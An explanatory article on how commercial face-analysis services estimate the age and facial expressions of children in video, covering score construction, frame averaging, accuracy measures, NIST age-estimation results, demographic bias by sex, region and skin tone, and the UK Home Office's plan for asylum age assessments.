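# Commercial Age and Facial-Expression Estimates for Children in Video: Accuracy, Demographic Bias and Use in Research

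## What do face-analysis services report about a face in a video?

A face-analysis service is commercial software, usually accessed over the internet, that takes an image of a face and returns attributes of it. These typically include an estimated age and scores for emotion words such as "happiness" or "fear". Megvii, a Chinese company, sells a service called Face++. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Amazon Rekognition, and Google includes a face detector in its image-recognition product, Cloud Vision. Microsoft's Face service was also a well-known choice until the company withdrew most of these features.

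To turn video into data, researchers split it into frames (still images), send each frame to a face-analysis company's servers and store the numbers that come back. *Extracting Emotions from Faces with Face++ (and Microsoft Azure)* (Küntzler, 2021), a tutorial for social scientists, shows that this takes little work. After registering for an access key, the user runs a short script on a folder of images and gets a table with one row per face. Some of the faces in such tables belong to minors, people under 18. Here, a child is someone under about 13, and a teenager is someone aged 13 to 17.

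True age is the number of years since birth, and apparent age is how old a face looks to observers. If most strangers would guess that a 16-year-old boy is 19, an estimate of 19 is three years off his true age but matches his apparent age. Similarly, an expression score, which is the number a service gives for an emotion word, describes how the face looks. It may or may not track affect, which is what the person feels.

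### From one frame to a set of numbers

Given a frame from a video, the software first searches for faces and returns a rectangle, in pixel coordinates, for each one it finds. In Küntzler's example, a photograph of Barack Obama, Face++ returned a box 195 pixels square, 300 pixels from the left edge and 146 from the top. Amazon's software also reports its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the box contains a face and not "a different object such as a tree" (AWS, *FaceDetail*).

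Small faces go undetected at this point. Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data* gives the smallest detectable face as 36 by 36 pixels in a frame of up to 1920 by 1080, and proportionally bigger in larger frames. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* recommends that a face span about 5% of the image's shorter side, which is 54 pixels in a 1920 by 1080 frame. The face of a child at the far end of the party table may be smaller than both.

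Next the software finds landmarks, easily located points such as the pupils and the tip of the nose, which make it possible to align the face. Microsoft's software returns 27 of them by default. The companies keep most of their procedures private, but Suresh, Yeo and Ong (2021) describe a typical research procedure in *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models*. They ran a face detector, aligned the faces by eye position, converted the images to grey and resized them to 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of their main network. Enlarging a 36-pixel face to this size stretches it about sixfold in each direction but adds no detail.

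The square then enters a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of weights that its makers adjust on labelled examples. The network that Suresh and colleagues used had already learned from a large face-recognition dataset, and they retrained it on pictures of expressions. Its inner layers turn the square into a long list of numbers, an internal description of the face. The last layer, called the classifier head, turns that description into labels. Age comes out separately, since an age is a point on a scale and an expression is a choice among words. (How the age estimate learns its trade, and how far off it is for minors, is a subject of its own.)

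For expressions, the training labels come from people looking at pictures. Microsoft's *Emotion Recognition for MS Cognitive Services* describes how more than ten crowd workers tagged each training image so that the network could learn the distribution of their answers. If seven taggers in ten see surprise in a face and three see fear, the network learns to output roughly 0.7 for surprise and 0.3 for fear. Such a score is best read as a prediction of how people would label the face. It is a poor measure of intensity, because a mild expression that everyone reads as fear can score higher than a strong one that only half of viewers read as surprise.

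### What comes back

A face-analysis service returns a short text file of names and values. Amazon's includes age and emotions only if the customer requests them. By default, it returns attributes such as a box around the face, facial landmarks and image quality. The companies also use different lists of emotions. AWS's *Emotion* gives Amazon's list, and Küntzler gives the Face++ list. Google's is in *偵測圖片中的臉孔和臉部特徵*, the Chinese edition of Google Cloud's guide to detecting faces. *Assessing the Influencing Factors on the Accuracy of Underage Facial Age Estimation* (Anda, Becker and colleagues, 2020) lists the attributes that Microsoft's service returned before the withdrawal.

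| Service | Age | Expression words | Form of the expression output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | a range, lowest to highest | happy, sad, angry, confused, disgusted, surprised, calm, fear, unknown | a confidence from 0 to 100 |
| Face++ | one number | anger, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness, surprise | seven scores on a scale to 100 |
| Google Cloud Vision | none | joy, sorrow, anger, surprise | words from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
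| Microsoft Face, until withdrawal | one number | neutral, anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise | eight scores on a scale to 1 |

Microsoft called its figure a "visual age", meaning apparent age. Amazon gives an age range. AWS's *AgeRange* gives the example of a 5-year-old whose range is 4 to 6 and a 6-year-old whose range is 4 to 8. Most statistical work needs a single number, and the midpoint is the obvious choice (5 and 6 in that example). Researchers who want to sort faces into children and teenagers must also decide how to classify a range of 11 to 15. Alibaba Cloud gives a single age with a standard deviation, a measure of its uncertainty. Its sample response gives an age of 29 with a deviation of 5. Google's response has no age field, according to the list of fields in Deno's *FaceAnnotation*.

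The seven Face++ expression scores appear to add up to 100, which matters to anyone who averages them. In the response that Küntzler prints, happiness is 99.937, fear is 0.063 and the other five are zero. One response cannot prove a rule, but fixed totals are common. Huawei's *MLFaceEmotion* states that the seven expression values in Huawei's software sum to 1, and hi-tech.ua's *Microsoft Emotion API*, a press report from the launch of Microsoft's tool, gives the same total for its eight. Researchers can check their own Face++ output by adding up the seven columns.

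If the total is fixed, one score can rise only when others fall. The usual formula is softmax. The network produces a raw number for each of seven emotion words, and the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of all seven. If the raw numbers are 4 for happiness, 1 for fear and 0 for the other five words, happiness scores 87.6 out of 100 and fear scores 4.4. If the smile then fades and the raw number for happiness drops to 1 while the others stay the same, the fear score rises to 26.0. A graph of that score would suggest that the child had become six times more fearful, although the network's raw number for fear had not changed.

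A fixed total also means that any six of the seven scores determine the seventh. A regression with an intercept therefore cannot include all seven, and if the analyst omits one, the coefficient on fear describes a rise in fear matched by an equal fall in the omitted expression. Amazon's scores may not have a fixed total, since AWS documents a range of 0 to 100 for each label but no rule about the sum.

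Google reports likelihoods in words, which avoids the false precision of a score such as 99.937, but researchers cannot average "possible" and "very unlikely" without first assigning arbitrary numbers to them. Google Cloud says it sorts likelihoods into coarse bins to give customers "highly stable results across model upgrades". Stability matters because companies replace the models behind these services without changing the product name, which is partly why Suresh and colleagues draw only limited conclusions from their own numerical comparison.

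The services also use different emotion labels. Google has no label for fear, which makes it unsuitable for a study of frightened children. ITPro's *Amazon claims AWS Rekognition can now detect fear* reported that Amazon added fear as an eighth emotion in 2019. Amazon uses "calm" where Face++ and Microsoft use "neutral", and this mismatch can make comparisons misleading. When Rekognition's top answer was "calm", Suresh and colleagues used its next-highest-scoring emotion instead, so Rekognition could not be scored as correct on any neutral face. In one of their test sets, 41% of the faces were neutral. They acknowledge this problem, which affects how their ranking of the services should be read.

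Face++ also limits its detection call to returning attributes for the five largest faces, as its *Emotion Recognition* explains. Further faces need a second call, which takes five at a time. In a classroom video, a researcher who doesn't notice this limit will get attributes only for the children nearest the camera.

### What the companies say the scores mean

Of the four services, AWS is the plainest about the limits of its results. It writes that its software judges only the "physical appearance of a person's face" and that customers should not treat the result as a finding about anyone's "internal emotional state". It adds that a person pretending to have a sad face might not be sad. It also forbids customers to use the output in ways that break the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act.

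The other services describe their output more loosely. Face++ advertises the ability to "analyze and identify emotion of detected faces" and offers "confidence scores for several kinds of emotions", but its product page doesn't warn that these scores may not show what the person feels. Google Cloud says its feature detects attributes such as emotional state or headwear, though emotional state is less directly visible. Microsoft used to say that its network "infers emotions from appearance", and described attributes such as age and emotion in its documentation as "general predictions, not actual classifications".

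AWS's interpretation is the one that fits how these networks learn, which is from pixels and the labels people attached to them. When Anda and colleagues ran pictures of minors through Microsoft's service, it reported moustaches and beards on one-year-olds, typically because there was food around the mouth. An expression score comes from the same kind of process. The practical difficulty is that the output appears under the heading "Emotions" with values like SAD and FEAR, while the caveat appears only in the manual.

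### What is still on sale

Microsoft, which launched its emotion tool in 2015, is the one large supplier that has withdrawn such features. In June 2022, it announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would retire features that "purport to infer emotional states and identity attributes", among them gender, age, smile, hair and makeup. New customers lost access on June 21, 2022, and existing ones had until June 30, 2023. Microsoft said that inferring emotion raised privacy concerns, that "emotions" has no agreed definition, and that the link between expression and feeling does not hold across regions, demographic groups and uses. It also feared that customers could use the wider set of attributes to subject people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. It kept the capabilities for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app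 for blind users.

Microsoft's current documentation lists emotion and gender estimates as retired but age as "limited", and Microsoft invites customers with a responsible use for age estimates to contact it. Suresh and colleagues had Microsoft results for only seven of their twelve datasets because the emotion service closed during their study, and nobody outside the company can now rerun older studies that used that service.

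In late 2026, researchers can still easily buy age and expression estimates from other companies. AWS still offered both age ranges and emotions in September 2026, for stored video as well as still images. Google's guide still covered its four emotions in August. Tencent Cloud's *DetectFaceAttributes*, updated on May 27, 2026, lists age and expression alongside gender and "beauty", and Alibaba Cloud's documentation from January includes an age and an emotion word. The latest evidence for Face++ is from December 2025, when its catalogue still listed age and emotion under *Face Attributes*.

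### From a whole video to one number

Video commonly runs at 25 or 30 frames per second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so researchers sample frames at equal intervals. Suresh and colleagues kept every 12th frame of acted clips that ran at 25 frames per second (about two per second) and every 30th frame of YouTube reaction videos (about one per second). Each sampled frame then goes separately through detection, alignment and the network. At one frame per second, a ten-minute video yields 600 images. Küntzler's script pauses for two seconds after each call because free accounts limit calls per minute, so processing those images takes at least 20 minutes.

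The last step is to average the frame scores. If a service returns fear scores s₁, s₂, … sₙ for the n frames in which it found the face, the video's fear score is their sum divided by n. Suppose a ten-second clip is sampled at one frame per second, and the child turns away in two of the frames. The other eight score 0, 0, 1, 62, 3, 0, 0 and 0 for fear, so the average is 8.25. An analyst who counts the two missing frames as zeros gets 6.6. One who labels each frame with its top-scoring word, as Suresh and colleagues did, might report that the child looked afraid in one frame out of eight, or 12.5%. All three figures are defensible, but readers of a study that reports only "mean fear" can't tell how it treated the missing frames. Averaging over a video also hides how the scores changed over time, since a steady 8.25 throughout the clip would give the same mean as one brief spike.

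Face-analysis services miss faces often enough to matter. On the YouTube reaction frames, Suresh and colleagues found that Amazon's software failed to detect a face in 2.7% of images, Face++ in 5.2% and Microsoft's in 11.6%. Küntzler also reports that Face++ found more faces than Microsoft's service, though Microsoft's classified emotions better in the faces it found. But on FER-2013, a set of web pictures only 48 pixels square, Face++ missed 67.9% and Microsoft's software 13.9%. Suresh and colleagues could not explain the reversal, though the small size of the pictures may be part of the reason.

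Küntzler's script gives every face in an image its own row but does not identify which face is the child's. Microsoft's former video service did follow faces and gave each an ID number, but Microsoft's *Announcing face and emotion detection for Azure Media Analytics* warned that the number might change if the software lost track of the face. A child who looked down and up again could therefore be recorded as two people. Researchers can use the service's own age estimates to separate children from adults, but errors in those estimates then change whose expressions enter the average.

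### Measures of accuracy

The standard measure of error in age estimates is mean absolute error, the average distance in years between estimated and true age. If three minors aged 4, 9 and 15 receive estimates of 6, 8 and 19, the distances are 2, 1 and 4 years, and the mean absolute error is 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3 years. Anda and colleagues measured an error of 2.08 years for Microsoft's service and 4.08 years for Amazon's on a large set of pictures of minors. Because the measure ignores direction, it cannot distinguish a service that estimates every child as two years too old, which would push many children over an age limit, from one that errs by two years in either direction at random.

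Researchers normally check expression labels against labels assigned by people. Küntzler advises having people label some of the study's own images and testing the services on those. If the images are chosen at random from the study's frames, they form a validation sample.

Suppose human coders find a fearful expression in 10 of 100 frames. The service labels 14 frames "fear", including 6 of the coders' 10. These counts give three measures.

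- Sensitivity is the share of faces that truly have a label which the service gives that label: 6 of 10, or 60%. Some papers call it the matching score or the true positive rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of faces without the label which the service wrongly gives it: 8 of 90, or 8.9%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of faces given the label that truly have it: 6 of 14, or 43%.

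The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the expression is. It equals sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p)), where s is the sensitivity, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of faces that truly show the expression. If the same service, with its 60% sensitivity and 8.9% false-positive rate, analyses 1,000 frames of which only 10 show fear, it still finds 6 of them but also mislabels 88 others, and the positive predictive value falls to about 6%. Strong fear is rare in most footage of children, so a respectable sensitivity is little evidence that any particular "fear" label is correct.

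Plain accuracy, the share of all faces labeled correctly, has a related weakness. In the test set where 41% of faces were neutral, a program that always answered "neutral" would score 41%. Guessing at random among seven labels would score 14.3%.

Differential error is measurement error whose size or direction differs between the groups a study compares. If a service adds 5 points to every child's fear score, the difference between boys and girls does not change. If it adds 5 points for girls only, the study will find that girls look more afraid, and a larger sample will make the finding look more certain.

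## How accurate are age estimates for children and teenagers, and for whom are they worst?

The best current software misses a teenager's true age by about two years on average when given a sharp, front-facing photograph, and several competing programs miss by four years or more. Errors are much smaller for babies. They tend to be largest for girls, for teenagers born in West or East Africa and for faces in poor images, although the pattern differs from program to program. An average error of two years is small enough to tell a toddler from a teenager but too large to tell a 16-year-old from an 18-year-old, and much of the practical trouble comes from people who use the estimates to make distinctions that fine.

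### How a network learns age

Engineers train age-estimation models on large sets of photographs of people whose ages are on record. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) describes SwinAge, a model built for Aadhaar, India's national identity system, to flag people who may have misstated their date of birth. It was trained on 1.45 million enrolment photographs.

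Age-estimation software, like expression software, first finds the face and aligns it. It rotates, shifts and rescales each picture until the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth are as close as possible to fixed positions in a 112-by-112-pixel square. Without this alignment, the average error rose from 2.94 years to 3.77. Alignment works less well on faces turned to the side because it distorts them.

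The network had already learned to recognise people. Training it to estimate age changed only its final layers, which convert its internal description of a face into an age and hold about 7.1 million of the model's 36 million weights. When the team trained the rest of the network as well, the average error fell by only 0.03 years, so a description good enough to tell people apart seems to contain nearly all the information about age that this design can extract.

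Training consists of repeated correction. The network guesses an age for each of 512 photographs, a formula turns the errors into a penalty, and the program nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. SwinAge went through this 80,000 times, and the penalty changed along the way. At the start it was half the squared error, so a miss of 2 years cost 2 points and a miss of 20 years cost 200. By the end it was

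1 − e^(−error² ÷ 18)

under which a 2-year miss costs 0.20, a 10-year miss 0.996 and a 20-year miss 1.000. Athar and colleagues made the switch because some recorded birth dates are wrong, and they did not want the network to chase them. The drawback is that people whose faces really are unusual for their age lose influence too. Once the penalty has flattened out, a correctly labelled 12-year-old whom the network takes for 25 has almost no effect on the weights.

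### Why children come out older

When a face is ambiguous, training a network to minimise squared error pushes its estimate towards the average age of similar-looking people in the training set, because guessing the average gives the smallest expected squared error. If most of those people are adults, the estimate will be too high for a child.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose the ages in a training set average 35, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, and the cues in a clear photograph point to the right age with a standard deviation of 5. If both follow a bell curve, the guess with the smallest squared error is

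35 + w × (c − 35), where w = 15² ÷ (15² + 5²) = 0.9

and c is the age that the cues point to. A child whose face points to 10 gets an estimate of 12.5. Now blur the image until the cues have a standard deviation of 10. The weight w drops to 0.69, and the same child comes out at 17.7. Real networks contain no such formula, but training on squared error pushes them towards the same behaviour. It is a sensible way to bet if the faces in use resemble the faces in training, and a study of schoolchildren breaks that condition completely.

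Some programs instead assign a probability to every possible age and return the average, weighted by those probabilities. The estimate can still be too high. If the network puts 80% on age 6 and 20% on age 30, it returns 10.8, an age to which it gave no probability. Estimates for very young children are also more likely to be too high because age can't go below zero. An estimate for a one-year-old can be at most one year too low, but it can be many years too high.

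The most extreme example of this drift is in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (Nowak, 2026). It tested widely used open-source age programs on pictures of children's faces and found errors of 18.7 to 22.9 years, because the programs systematically mistook children for adults. Retraining a general age model on ages 0 to 12 reduced the mean absolute error to 1.94 years. This is a large improvement, but the narrow age range makes it look better than it is. If the test ages were spread evenly from 0 to 12, a program that answered "6" for every picture would have a mean absolute error of 3.2 years.

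Whether this drift occurs depends on the training set. SwinAge was trained on photographs of people of every age from 0 to 75, with fewer at the youngest and oldest ages, and its typical error was 0.75 years around age 5, 2.07 around age 18 and 3.76 around age 60. Children change quickly and visibly, so their ages are easier to estimate than adults' once a network has trained on enough photographs of them. If a face-analysis service does not disclose the ages in its training set, researchers cannot predict whether its estimates will drift.

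### Microsoft and Amazon on 21,800 minors

In the largest test of the well-known commercial services on minors, Anda and colleagues (2020) measured errors of 2.08 years for Microsoft and 4.08 years for Amazon on pictures of more than 21,800 minors. The results are now mainly of historical interest because Microsoft has restricted its age estimates and Amazon may have replaced its model several times.

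The comparison also favored Microsoft. Anda and colleagues used the VisAGe dataset, whose makers had checked the pictures in three stages, with tools that included Microsoft's own age estimates and human votes on each picture. Rejecting a picture because Microsoft's estimate looked wrong would have removed one of Microsoft's errors from the test. The voters could have corrected for this, so the size of the advantage is unknown, but the true gap between the companies is probably smaller than the two years measured.

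The more useful part of the study is its search for warning signs of error. Anda and colleagues calculated how strongly the other attributes that Microsoft's service returned, such as blur, makeup and facial hair, correlated with the error in age. For one-year-olds, the strongest correlates were sideburns and the food-stain moustaches and beards mentioned earlier. Among errors above five years, facial hair was again a strong correlate at ages 5, 6, 9 and 10, as were an "anger" score at age 4 and a high level of blur at age 7.

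A single misreading of the image probably produces both errors, rather than the false beard causing the wrong age, so a beard reported on a toddler is a useful sign that the age estimate is wrong too. At ages 11 to 18, no attribute correlated strongly with the large errors, so researchers cannot rely on the service's own quality flags to weed out its worst estimates of teenagers.

### NIST's running evaluation

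The best current evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests age-estimation software on about 11.5 million photographs. NIST keeps the evaluation open, and each developer can submit a new algorithm every four months. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods and results, and as of its August 2025 update it covered 33 algorithms.

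The photographs come from four sources:

- 6.2 million visa photographs from US consulates in Mexico, of people of all ages
- 1.5 million police mugshots, from age 17
- 1.1 million portraits from US immigration offices, from age 14, of people born in more than 100 countries
- 2.7 million webcam pictures of travellers at the US border, from age 14

NIST's evaluation, the best test in the field, includes children under 14 only in its Mexican visa photographs, so it provides almost no evidence about how accuracy for younger children varies with their origins. None of the 33 algorithms tested came from Amazon, Megvii, Microsoft or Google. The results show what the technology can do, but researchers who use Rekognition or Face++ cannot assume that their service does as well.

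On the visa photographs, the most accurate algorithm had a mean absolute error of 0.34 years for babies under one and 3.5 years for thirty-year-olds. NIST reports ages 13 to 16 separately because of online-safety rules. In the first results for this group, from May 2024, errors ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years, according to Biometric Update's trade news report *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. A later Biometric Update report, *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*, put the lowest error at 2.06 years, by the British company Yoti, and the tenth lowest at 3.86.

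If the 13- to 16-year-olds are spread evenly across those four years, a program that always answered "15" would have a mean absolute error of one year, compared with 2.06 years for the real software. The software has a harder task because it isn't given that age range. But a researcher who already knows that everyone in the video is 13 to 16 learns very little from the estimates. If the errors follow a bell curve and don't depend on age, only about a sixth of the variation among the estimates reflects real differences in age, and the rest is noise.

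On the visa photographs of all ages, 30 of the 33 algorithms overestimated age on average, typically by one or two years.

Some algorithms have improved quickly. NIST measures how often software takes a 17-year-old for 25 or older, which is a false-positive rate as defined earlier. On the immigration portraits, the best algorithm did so for 4.7% of 17-year-olds in May 2024 and 1.9% in August 2025. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that the best rate in May 2026 was 1.7%, from the German company Dermalog. Dermalog's previous entry had a rate of 15.2%, so results for an old version can be a poor guide to the current one. The best algorithm also depends on how it is judged. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that the rankings change with the weight given to each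 age, the demographic group, the image resolution and the age limit.

### Poor images

The border photographs are taken in less controlled conditions than studio portraits. An officer points a webcam at a traveller, who may be looking slightly away, often against a bright background, and the system shrinks the image to 240 by 300 pixels. The pupils are on average 38 pixels apart, which is more than the width of the smallest face that Microsoft's service accepts. Many faces in ordinary video are smaller than those in the border photographs.

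Hanaoka and colleagues give the mean absolute error, in years, for boys and girls aged 14 to 17 on both kinds of photograph. Some of the 33 algorithms:

| Algorithm | Boys, office portrait | Boys, border webcam | Girls, office portrait | Girls, border webcam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (June 2025) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Regula (July 2025) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Cognitec (July 2025) | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
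| Yoti (July 2025) | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Incode (March 2025) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Jumio (August 2024) | 3.0 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 9.4 |

Idemia's error barely changes, while Yoti's error for boys nearly doubles. The six algorithms are not perfectly representative, since a few algorithms did slightly better on the border pictures. Resolution, head angle and lighting all differ in the comparison, and Hanaoka and colleagues have not separated their effects. NIST has since begun to report error by the number of pixels between the pupils, using mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. Researchers can measure this distance in their own video frames.

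### What NIST has published on video

NIST's video results show how much age estimates vary from frame to frame, not how accurate they are. Hanaoka and colleagues used close-up clips of 482 people looking at a camera for 30 seconds, at 30 frames per second, and estimated the age in every frame separately. They then averaged each person's estimates and measured how far the single-frame estimates strayed from that average. Because the calculation doesn't use true age, software that estimated a 10-year-old's age as 20 in every frame would get a perfect score.

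A smaller set of 29 clips shows people turning their heads to each side, to a maximum of 30 to 60 degrees. NIST compares each age estimate with the person's average estimate while facing forward, and uses a regression to predict how much more the estimates deviate as the head turns. It posts the results for each algorithm on the evaluation's web page. The published description doesn't give the people's ages, and the clips are high-quality recordings with almost no movement except the turning head.

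Two demonstrations on single adults are easier to picture. One of the NIST scientists, Patrick Grother, filmed himself with a phone for a minute. The estimates varied considerably from frame to frame even while he sat still, and varied more when he talked, smiled and frowned. They also tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses. The other demonstration used 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000 with the same pose. From one photograph to the next, the estimated age changed by one to three years on average, depending on the algorithm. Most of the algorithms also made him several years too old for decades on end, an error that no amount of averaging over frames would remove. (Averaging the ages of several different people in a frame creates further problems, which belong with the other uses of the scores in research.)

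Nowak's field trial is closer to real footage. Six cameras recorded a working farm in Zimbabwe for seventeen days, producing 38.7 million frames. Nowak concluded that camera placement mattered more than model quality, that people could not check the age estimates for small, backlit faces, and that face-based methods could not estimate the ages of children under seven in that setting.

NIST has also tested algorithms that accept a second photograph of the same person at a known age, an option that suits long-term studies. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, a set of slides on the evaluation, reports that the second photograph cut Idemia's mean absolute error from 3.02 to 1.99 years and Yoti's from 3.00 to 2.61. A study that follows the same children and has their birth dates hardly needs an age estimate, but the gain shows how much of the error comes from some people looking old or young for their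 age.

### What an error of two years does at an age limit

Suppose a researcher wants to keep only minors and discards every face with an estimated age of 18 or more. If the software has no bias and its errors follow a bell curve with a mean absolute error of 2 years, the standard deviation of the errors is about 2.5 years (2 divided by 0.798).

A boy who has just turned 16 is 2 years, or 0.8 standard deviations, below the limit of 18. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that his estimate is over the limit is about 21%, so the researcher loses roughly one in five boys of that age. The chance is 35% at exactly 17, 12% at 15 and 5% at 14. With the 4.08-year error that Anda and colleagues measured for Amazon, the chance for a 16-year-old rises to 35%.

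The same errors let adults into the sample, since a 20-year-old has a 21% chance of an estimate below 18. To keep out 99% of people who have just turned 18, the researcher would have to lower the cut-off to about 12, which would exclude nearly all teenagers from the study. Separating children from teenagers is no easier, because a child of exactly 11 has a 21% chance of an estimate of 13 or older.

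Shops and websites deal with this by adding a buffer. Where the legal age is 18, they commonly accept only people whose estimated age is 25 or more and ask everyone else for proof. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, even a 16-year-old about to turn 17 would have only a 0.07% chance of passing. But when Hanaoka and colleagues ran one of the best algorithms, from Idemia, on real portraits, it estimated that 0.8% of 16-year-olds were 25 or older, more than ten times that share, although its average error was slightly below two years. Large errors are much more common than the bell curve predicts, partly because the overall figure combines groups for whom the software works well with groups for whom it works badly.

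Error rates for all under-18s look better than the figures above because they include toddlers, who are easy to tell from adults. Athar and colleagues report that SwinAge estimated 5.67% of all under-18s to be 18 or older. They note that the rate would be higher among those close to 18, and that is the rate that matters for a study of teenagers.

### Girls and boys

Age estimates are less accurate for girls than for boys in most tests. On the immigration portraits, 30 of the 33 algorithms mistook girls aged 14 to 17 for 25 or older more often than they did boys of the same age. The gap can be very large. Yoti's July 2025 algorithm made this error for 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys. In SwinAge's Indian test set, the mean absolute error was 3.10 years for females and 2.79 for males, with the widest differences between ages 15 and 20. Earlier, Anda and colleagues found lower accuracy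 for females in four age services.

Makeup and styling are the usual explanation for the gap, and Athar and colleagues suggest them too. This fits with the gap peaking in the late teens. Makeup can make an adult look younger by hiding wrinkles and spots, but it probably makes a 15-year-old look older, mainly because it is a sign of adulthood. Anda and colleagues found that lip makeup was the cosmetic most closely linked to error, though the link was weak and appeared only at some ages. Makeup is very unlikely to explain the whole gap, because they also found that, among the worst estimates, errors were larger for two-year-old girls than for two-year-old boys.

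Three algorithms instead overestimated boys' ages more often. A researcher therefore can't apply a standard correction for sex without testing the particular service. If the service overestimates girls' ages more often, a study that drops faces with estimates over 18 will drop more girls than boys, and the girls who remain will be the younger-looking ones.

### Region of birth

NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and skin tone, which it does not try to measure from the pictures, and groups 34 countries into six regions. In Hanaoka's slides, the mean absolute error for ages 14 to 30 on good-quality portraits ranged from 1.8 years for Eastern European men to 3.3 years for East African women.

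The differences are sharper at the edge of adulthood. Hanaoka and colleagues give the share of 17-year-olds, by sex and region, whom each algorithm took for 25 or older. These are six of them:

| Algorithm | West African girls | West African boys | East Asian girls | East Asian boys | Eastern European girls | Eastern European boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 9% | 3% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 2% | 0% |
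| Idemia (June 2025) | 7% | 3% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 3% | 0% |
| Innovatrics (June 2025) | 22% | 6% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 2% | 0% |
| Yoti (July 2025) | 14% | 4% | 12% | 2% | 5% | 0.6% |
| ROC (October 2024) | 18% | 8% | 10% | 4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Neurotechnology (July 2024) | 9% | 10% | 26% | 37% | 14% | 6% |

At least 19 of the 33 algorithms performed worst on West African girls. Innovatrics' algorithm estimated that more than one in five of these girls were 25 or older, compared with none of the Eastern European boys. Each group had 316 to 1,563 pictures, so individual percentages can be off by several points, but that is not enough to explain this gap.

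The group with the worst estimates varies by algorithm and is not always African girls. Neurotechnology's previous algorithm estimated that 84% of West African boys were 25 or older. The next version cut this to 10%, but its rate for East Asian boys stayed at about 37%. Dermalog's January 2025 algorithm placed 31% of Eastern European girls and 29% of East Asian girls at 25 or older, compared with 11% of East African girls. Hanaoka and colleagues expect such differences to be specific to each algorithm, because developers train on their own collections and AI models tend to do worse on groups that are scarce in the training data. The gaps can also close, as in the May 2026 round, when Innovatrics brought its average error for East African males and females below 3.5 years.

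A single bias correction would therefore make estimates more accurate for some children and less accurate for others. Region of birth is also a crude proxy, because "South Asia" covers countries from Afghanistan to Bangladesh, and a teenager in a Nigerian family in London was probably born in Britain.

### Skin tone

The main test of age estimates by skin tone covers celebrities, not minors. For *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) chose 80 celebrities, 20 in each combination of darker or lighter skin and male or female, with 20 pictures of each person. They sorted skin tone with the help of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to rank skin from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). In October 2019, they ran the pictures through the services of Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a smaller American company, and counted an estimated age as correct if it was within an 8-year margin.

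Microsoft's accuracy was 74%, Amazon's 58% and Clarifai's 55%. Microsoft was 18 percentage points more accurate for lighter-skinned people than for darker-skinned people, and Amazon was 17 points more accurate. Clarifai, the least accurate overall, had a gap of only 1 point. All three were about 10 to 12 points more accurate for men than for women. Raji and colleagues found the largest gaps when they grouped people by both skin tone and gender. Microsoft and Amazon were each 29 points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for the group with the highest accuracy.

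Raji and colleagues point out that these two companies had almost eliminated their gaps in recognising gender, which earlier public audits had exposed, while the gaps in age remained. They suggest that companies fix the gaps that outside audits measure. This is discouraging for minors, because nobody seems to have published a similar audit of age estimates for children by skin tone. Such an audit would also need a smaller margin than 8 years, which would count an estimate of 17 for a 9-year-old as correct.

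### Smiling

Expression changes estimated age, which matters in a study that measures expressions. Ganel, Sofer and Goodale compared human observers with a large sample of AI systems in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated in current AI technology* (2022). People overestimated the age of smiling faces, and the AI systems did so even more. The systems were less accurate than people overall, and their accuracy dropped more for smiling faces than for neutral ones and more for women than for men.

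A likely reason is that a smile creases the skin around the eyes, and a network has learned to associate creases with age. But the faces were of adults, and a child's smile creates fewer lines, so the effect may be weaker in minors. The direction of the effect is also unsettled, as Anda and colleagues cite earlier research in which the ages of happy faces were mostly underestimated.

If smiling does shift age estimates for children, it can distort comparisons of expression between age groups. A researcher might find that the older children in a video smile more partly because the software classed some children as older when they smiled. Researchers can rule this out by taking ages from school or family records.

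### The Home Office's plan for asylum seekers

The line at 18 is especially contentious in the British asylum system. Local councils care for asylum seekers whom officials accept as children, while those judged to be adults can be placed in adult accommodation or detention. Many arrive without documents, so border officials often have to judge their age by appearance and behaviour. In July 2025, the minister for border security and asylum, Angela Eagle, told Parliament that the Home Office considered facial age estimation the most cost-effective technology for disputed cases and could bring it into age assessments during 2026 if further tests went well.

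The government argues that the software is quick and cheap, was trained on millions of faces of known age, and would help officials check their own judgement. It also argues that the present system wrongly places some children among adults and some adults among children. Human Rights Watch and the Refugee Council opposed the plan, questioning its accuracy and ethics. Human Rights Watch argued that an algorithm cannot allow for children whose faces have aged early through trauma and violence.

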